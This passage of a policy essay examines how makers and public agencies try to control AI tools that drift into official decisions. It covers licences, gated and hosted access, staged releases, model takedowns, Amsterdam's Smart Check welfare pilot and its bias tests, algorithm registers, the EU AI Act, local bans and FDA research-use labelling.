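A maker also has to find out about a breach before it can act. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking whether users keep to a licence "severely lacking". Software can detect that a project contains a certain model, but not that a caseworker is using it to decide who gets benefits. The people whom the agency scores have the strongest reason to complain, but they are not parties to the licence.

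A licence may still deter cautious buyers, especially large institutions that fear bad publicity. A public agency's lawyers, for example, might reject a tool whose terms forbid the planned use. None of these studies measured this effect.

### Choosing who gets access

With controlled access, the maker decides who may use a tool instead of relying on users to follow its terms. The simplest method is an application form that makes people accept the maker's conditions before they can download the tool. The maker may also ask who they are or approve each person. Longpre and colleagues found that models with such conditions accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost none in 2022. A form gives the maker a list of users to contact if the maker finds a fault, but a single approved user can share the file with others. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to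 researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the online forum 4chan.

Hosted access gives the maker much more control. The model stays on computers the maker runs or rents, and users send it requests over the internet.

| | Hosted by the maker | Downloaded by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The maker has account records | The maker may know only the number of downloads |
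| What they do with it | The maker can monitor requests | The maker has to rely on what users reveal |
| Correcting a fault | One update reaches everyone | Each user has to install the new version |
| Stopping a forbidden use | The maker can close the account | The maker has to persuade the user or go to court |
| Withdrawing the tool | The service ends for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
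| Independent checks | Outsiders depend on the maker's cooperation | Anyone can test the file and repeat the test later |

Hosts do use these powers. OpenAI has reported finding and shutting down foreign influence campaigns on its service. Such reports show that a host can catch some misuse, but not how much it misses.

A company that hosts an AI tool can cut users off, but it has a reason not to if it earns money from each one, so it is less likely to act against a paying public agency. Veterans Affairs was already paying for the OpenAI model behind Sahil Lavingia's contract-cutting script, and for years Clearview encouraged police officers to search freely on its own service.

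Hosting also has a serious disadvantage for people affected by a decision, who may be unable to check the result. The Dutch inspectorate could check OxRec's software against a published formula, but Eric Loomis could not check his COMPAS score this way. A maker can reduce this problem by giving outside researchers special access or by publishing the method while keeping control of the working service. Otherwise, controlled access may prevent some bad uses but make errors in the permitted ones harder to find.

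### How much time does a staged release buy?

In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, or gives it to selected users first, so that people can observe its effects before everyone has it. Henderson and Lemley note that in 2024 a US government agency suggested lawmakers could require this for some models.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between stages were meant to give people time to study the risks.

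In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had therefore kept a model of that size out of public hands for about six months. When it released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped people to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

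A more recent case suggests a similar timescale. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The strict limits lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

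Other developers' downloadable models limit how long such a restriction can work. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures are averages across tests and measure the gap from public release, so a company that keeps a model to itself for longer may gain more time, though it can still expect to gain only months.

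Anthropic was trying to stop attackers, who will look for another model if one is withheld. But a probation service or benefits office often adopts a tool because somebody offered it, and may not look for a substitute. Withholding a tool might therefore delay drift into official decisions for longer than it delays crime, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The delay helps only if someone uses it to run the right tests. Researchers can't find out in three months whether a score predicts reoffending over two years among people released today, but they can test it on old records, as OxRec's developers did for the Netherlands, and watch a few officers use the software.

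### Taking a tool back

When OpenAI withdrew its hosted text classifier in July 2023, nobody could keep using it. Withdrawing a file that people have already downloaded does much less to stop its use, as happened with the academic face datasets and a popular model.

In August 2024, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had released in 2022. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that people had used the model to produce images of child sexual abuse. Other users quickly replaced the missing page. Comfy-Org calls its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive and offers a file identical to Runway's. On a help forum, a user called aki0327 complained that they couldn't see or accept the licence agreement, and received a link to another copy.

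The takedown achieved little, judging by download figures from Longpre and colleagues. They ranked models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, and the archive came fifth with 1.1%. Together they had a larger share than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Some of these downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically rather than from people who chose it, but that software was also using a replacement for the page Runway removed.

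A host that announces a withdrawal in advance may even help people get round it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models made to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to people with legitimate uses, who need time to change their systems, but it also lets others make copies.

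The law can add some force to a recall. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, covers companies that license a model and then remove its ability to mark content as AI-generated. Henderson and Lemley explain that the maker must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and that the company must stop using the model. A public agency would probably obey such an order, but somebody would have to check that it had stopped using the model, because the file would remain on its computers.

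### Did any agency listen to an author's protest?

Authors who object in public can reach people who never read the documentation, but their protests have rarely stopped a programme. Chicago police kept using their risk scores for more than three years after Andrew Papachristos's article in the *Chicago Tribune*, and stopped when the grant ran out.

Quitting the research had no visible effect either. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast and popular program for detecting objects in images. In February 2020 he announced he had stopped working on computer vision because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He had already released the code, and other researchers published the next version in April. Models based on YOLO are among the most downloaded in Hugging Face's history, according to Longpre and colleagues. Redmon may have influenced other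 scientists' choices, which download figures don't measure.

Authors had more influence when they gave evidence in court. A Wisconsin judge shortened Paul Zilly's prison term after hearing Tim Brennan's testimony about COMPAS, and Arkansas restored Ethel Jacobs's care hours after Brant Fries recalculated which group she belonged in. But both states kept using the tools for other people.

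## Which controls on the adopting agency slowed the drift?

An agency can stop itself if it has arranged to find out whether a tool works, though an author's protest rarely stops it. In November 2023 Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for flagging suspicious welfare applications, after a live pilot of a few months. The city had built the model itself, so it was not overriding an outside researcher's caveat. The case is still useful because its pilot, unlike Chicago's, ended with a decision.

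### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

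Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

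To test for bias, the city first had to decide which kind of error counted as unfair. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
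| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, closing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

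The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

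To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between investigation and traits common among migrants. In a new test on past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city hadn't checked for that.

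### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the other direction:

| Group | First model, past applications | Corrected model, past applications | Corrected model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | About equal | Dutch more likely |
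| Sex | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |

The model also led to more investigations than the caseworkers had, and the people it flagged were hardly more likely to need one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. For example, wrongly flagging 44 women and 36 men, out of equal numbers of each, would be a 22% difference that chance alone could easily produce.

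Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' check. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier performance on other applications.

### Who objected, and why the city could stop

The Participation Council, 15 people who represented the city's welfare clients, opposed the project from the time city staff first presented it to them in autumn 2021. Their criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They considered it disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, with approval from its own data protection bodies and the consultancy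 Deloitte.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off than the averages showed. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, believed the clients would never have accepted any version. After the poor results, he wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project instead, and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm.

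*Project overview*, a page by the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes its ending to concerns in the city council. The figures that the city gave Lighthouse Reports contradict the claim that the results were positive, though political pressure clearly contributed to the ending too.

The city could stop the Smart Check pilot because it had decided beforehand that the model had to be unbiased and outperform caseworkers, whose performance it had measured. The pilot was also short enough for caseworkers to take back their old task. The city had built the model in-house for roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, so it had no supplier to compensate. An elected politician would also have had to defend the results in public.

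When the Dutch probation service considered pausing OxRec in 2025, it had used the tool for seven years and included it in every advisory report. The service told the justice inspectorate that stopping would seriously disrupt its work. An agency can therefore end a tool much more easily during a pilot than after staff depend on it.

After stopping its welfare pilot, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. In January 2024 it also abolished the Participation Council, the welfare clients' body that had warned against the pilot, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

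### What does local validation miss?

Smart Check did well on past applications and badly on new ones, so even a careful local validation can't replace a live trial. Local validation also can't catch mistakes that programmers make afterwards, as happened with OxRec.

Staff can also misread a correct result. Dutch probation officers use a separate tool, STATIC-99R, for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate's report, a "high" label on STATIC-99R means a risk of 19.6% or more. On OxRec, "high" starts at 30% for violence and at 50% for any offence. Officers see a percentage for OxRec but only points and a label for STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both. Neither a validation study nor a software test would catch this mistake.

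Continuing monitoring, which compares scores with what people later did, could have exposed OxRec's worst fault years earlier. The formulas for former prisoners and non-prisoners had been swapped. By 2021 the service could have followed everyone scored in 2018 for two years. If it had looked at the two groups separately, it should have found former prisoners reoffending more than predicted and the others less. An overall average might have hidden the fault, because the errors partly cancel out. Supervision that prevents some offences would also lower reoffending rates, but it would tend to do so in both groups.

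The service had not repeated its validation by the time the inspectorate investigated in 2025, but a new one was under way by February 2026, according to the Algorithm Register. The inspectorate advised the service to validate its risk tools regularly, retrain the formula on recent Dutch data, check the software after every change, and report its progress every six months.

### Do public registers change how agencies use a tool?

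A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use and describes their purposes and safeguards. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the Dutch Algorithm Register in spring 2023. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, correctly lists the model as "out of use". But after its last change in September 2025, it still described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing applications, two claims that the pilot had contradicted. The entry doesn't explain why the city stopped.

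The probation service had not registered its risk tools when the inspectorate investigated them in 2025. Four days after the service paused OxRec, the tool's entry in the Algorithm Register promised "meaningful human intervention" and cited research showing that officers used the tool as intended. The entry didn't mention the programming mistakes or the inspectorate's doubts about whether officers were exercising independent judgement.

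Agencies write these entries themselves, so the entries tend to read like a defence of the tool. In both cases, the agency changed what it did in response to test results or an inspector, and recorded the change in the register afterwards. Amsterdam's wider disclosure was more informative. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model, and ran the journalists' tests on personal data that it couldn't legally release. The journalists discovered the bias against parents this way, although the city had already ended the pilot when they published.

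Making disclosure compulsory doesn't guarantee it either. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify.

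### What the EU AI Act asks of an agency

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these controls legal duties. It exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption would not cover a probation service that used a research model to advise on a real suspect, because research would no longer be the model's only purpose.

The Act also exempts most testing before a system goes on sale or into use, but not tests in real-world conditions. To run such a test outside a supervised "sandbox" for a listed high-risk use, which includes uses in policing, welfare and the courts, a developer must submit a plan to a regulator and register the test. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. People must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Law enforcement bodies may skip consent if asking for it would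 make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm anyone. In every case, somebody must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output.

These conditions resemble the time-limited experiments that Marion Oswald and her co-authors proposed for Durham's police. Smart Check's pilot would have met the time limit. The consent condition would have been harder to meet, since people who need welfare may not feel free to refuse the office that decides whether they get it.

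Once a high-risk system is in regular use, the agency must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign trained staff who can overrule it. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The rule most relevant to drift is that an organisation takes on the legal duties of a maker if it puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. It could then no longer leave responsibility with a developer who had advised against that use.

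Agencies don't yet have to meet the high-risk duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that a 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were postponed mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

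Systems on the market before December 2027 fall under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could discourage repairs, because an agency that leaves a faulty model alone keeps the 2030 deadline, while one that rebuilds it in 2028 may have to comply at once. By 2030, the probation service will have had OxRec for 12 years.

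### Is a regression formula AI?

The high-risk duties would apply to OxRec only if it counted as AI. The probation service argued that it didn't, because it doesn't keep learning while officers use it. The inspectorate replied that the Act says an AI system "may" adapt after release, so adapting isn't required. It considered OxRec to be AI because OxRec had learned its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners.

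It also considered whether the Act banned OxRec, because the Act forbids predicting crime solely by profiling people. It concluded that the ban does not apply because an officer makes the final assessment. OxRec's legality therefore depends on officers exercising independent judgement, which the inspectorate feared they did not always do.

In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, published in a Dutch law journal in July 2026, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues examined the inspectorate's view more closely and found it defensible but too confident. The best reason to exclude OxRec is that it uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Researchers decide in advance which facts to include and how to combine them, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that researchers did not specify, for example that young people with many convictions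 form a distinct risk group.

That distinction is less clear than it looks. Spam filters often use naive Bayes, which also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists routinely call naive Bayes machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues note that methodologists tend to separate the fields by purpose, with statistics explaining relationships and machine learning predicting new cases. By that standard, OxRec is machine learning.

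They were not persuaded by the inspectorate's argument that STATIC-99R and two related tools were exempt because people had devised the scoring rules. Those rules also came from statistical research, and the exemption seems to be meant for simple software that sorts or filters records. Officers could fill in some such tools on paper, and then the Act wouldn't apply because no machine is involved.

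A broad definition of AI could bring much of the ordinary statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect people's liberty, even though the Act lists that use as high-risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition. Regardless of how AI is defined, European privacy law already required the probation service to assess the risks of profiling people in writing, and the inspectorate found that it had not done so for any of its four risk tools.

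### Do local bans work?

A city can avoid some of these questions by banning a use altogether. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had already stopped using PredPol, but the ban made it harder to start another such programme. The council can still approve a tool only if there is scientific evidence that it works and does not perpetuate bias.

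Bans on face recognition are harder to enforce because officers can ask someone else to run the search. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's 2019 ban, none of which produced a match. It also reported that officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches since a 2020 ban.

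New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, allowing police to search for suspects in violent crimes if they reported the searches to the city council. The Post reported in May 2025 that for about two years, officers had received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report.

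The figures from San Francisco and Austin are small compared with the hundreds or thousands of searches that some police forces ran during Clearview's free trials. This suggests that the bans reduced use even though some officers evaded them. But the figures include only recorded searches, and nobody has published a proper comparison of searches before and after a ban. A ban on a city's own software should therefore also cover requests to outsiders and require officers to log them. Detroit's settlement has the further advantage that a federal court can enforce it.

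### "For research use only"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell diagnostic products that are still in the research phase without the usual review, as long as the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." In guidance published in 2013, the FDA said it considers the maker's conduct as well as the label when deciding what a product is for. For example, it looks at whether the company advertises the product for diagnosis, tells customers how to interpret patients' results, or helps a laboratory validate it for clinical use.

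The FDA had applied this idea in 2010, when it wrote to Illumina, a maker of genetic testing equipment. Illumina had labelled a product for research only but supplied it to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold health-related tests to the public. The FDA objected that Illumina knew how these customers were using the product.

The FDA later became more cautious about treating a maker's knowledge of an unapproved use as evidence that the maker intended it. A 2011 draft of the guidance advised companies not to sell research products to laboratories that they knew would use them on patients, but the final version dropped this advice. In 2021 it amended its general rule on intended use to say that such knowledge is not enough, by itself, to show intent.

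The rules for laboratories have changed more. Many laboratories make their own tests, sometimes with research-only components, and for decades the FDA mostly chose not to regulate these tests. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in oversight over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, holding that the FDA had no authority to regulate the tests as medical devices. The FDA formally withdrew the rule that September. A company that sells a research kit must still be careful how it promotes the kit, but a laboratory that turns the kit into a test for patients mainly has to follow separate rules on laboratory quality.

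A similar rule for software would depend on what a developer did besides publishing a caveat. Clearview told officers in its code of conduct to verify every match, but it also gave them free searches and urged them to "run wild", which would count heavily against it. OpenAI's case would be less clear, because it advised against high-risk uses of Whisper but licensed the model for commercial products. Nabla would be easier to judge, since it adapted Whisper for doctors and sold it to them. The EU's AI Act already partly takes this approach, because it bases a system's intended purpose on the maker's sales material and public statements as well as its instructions.

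Such a rule works best when a company sells a product and supports its customers. It would do little about an agency that downloads a free model and adapts it without telling anyone, much as a laboratory builds its own test from research components. To prevent drift in such cases, the law has to place duties on the agency too, as the AI Act does when an organisation puts a system to a new high-risk use.
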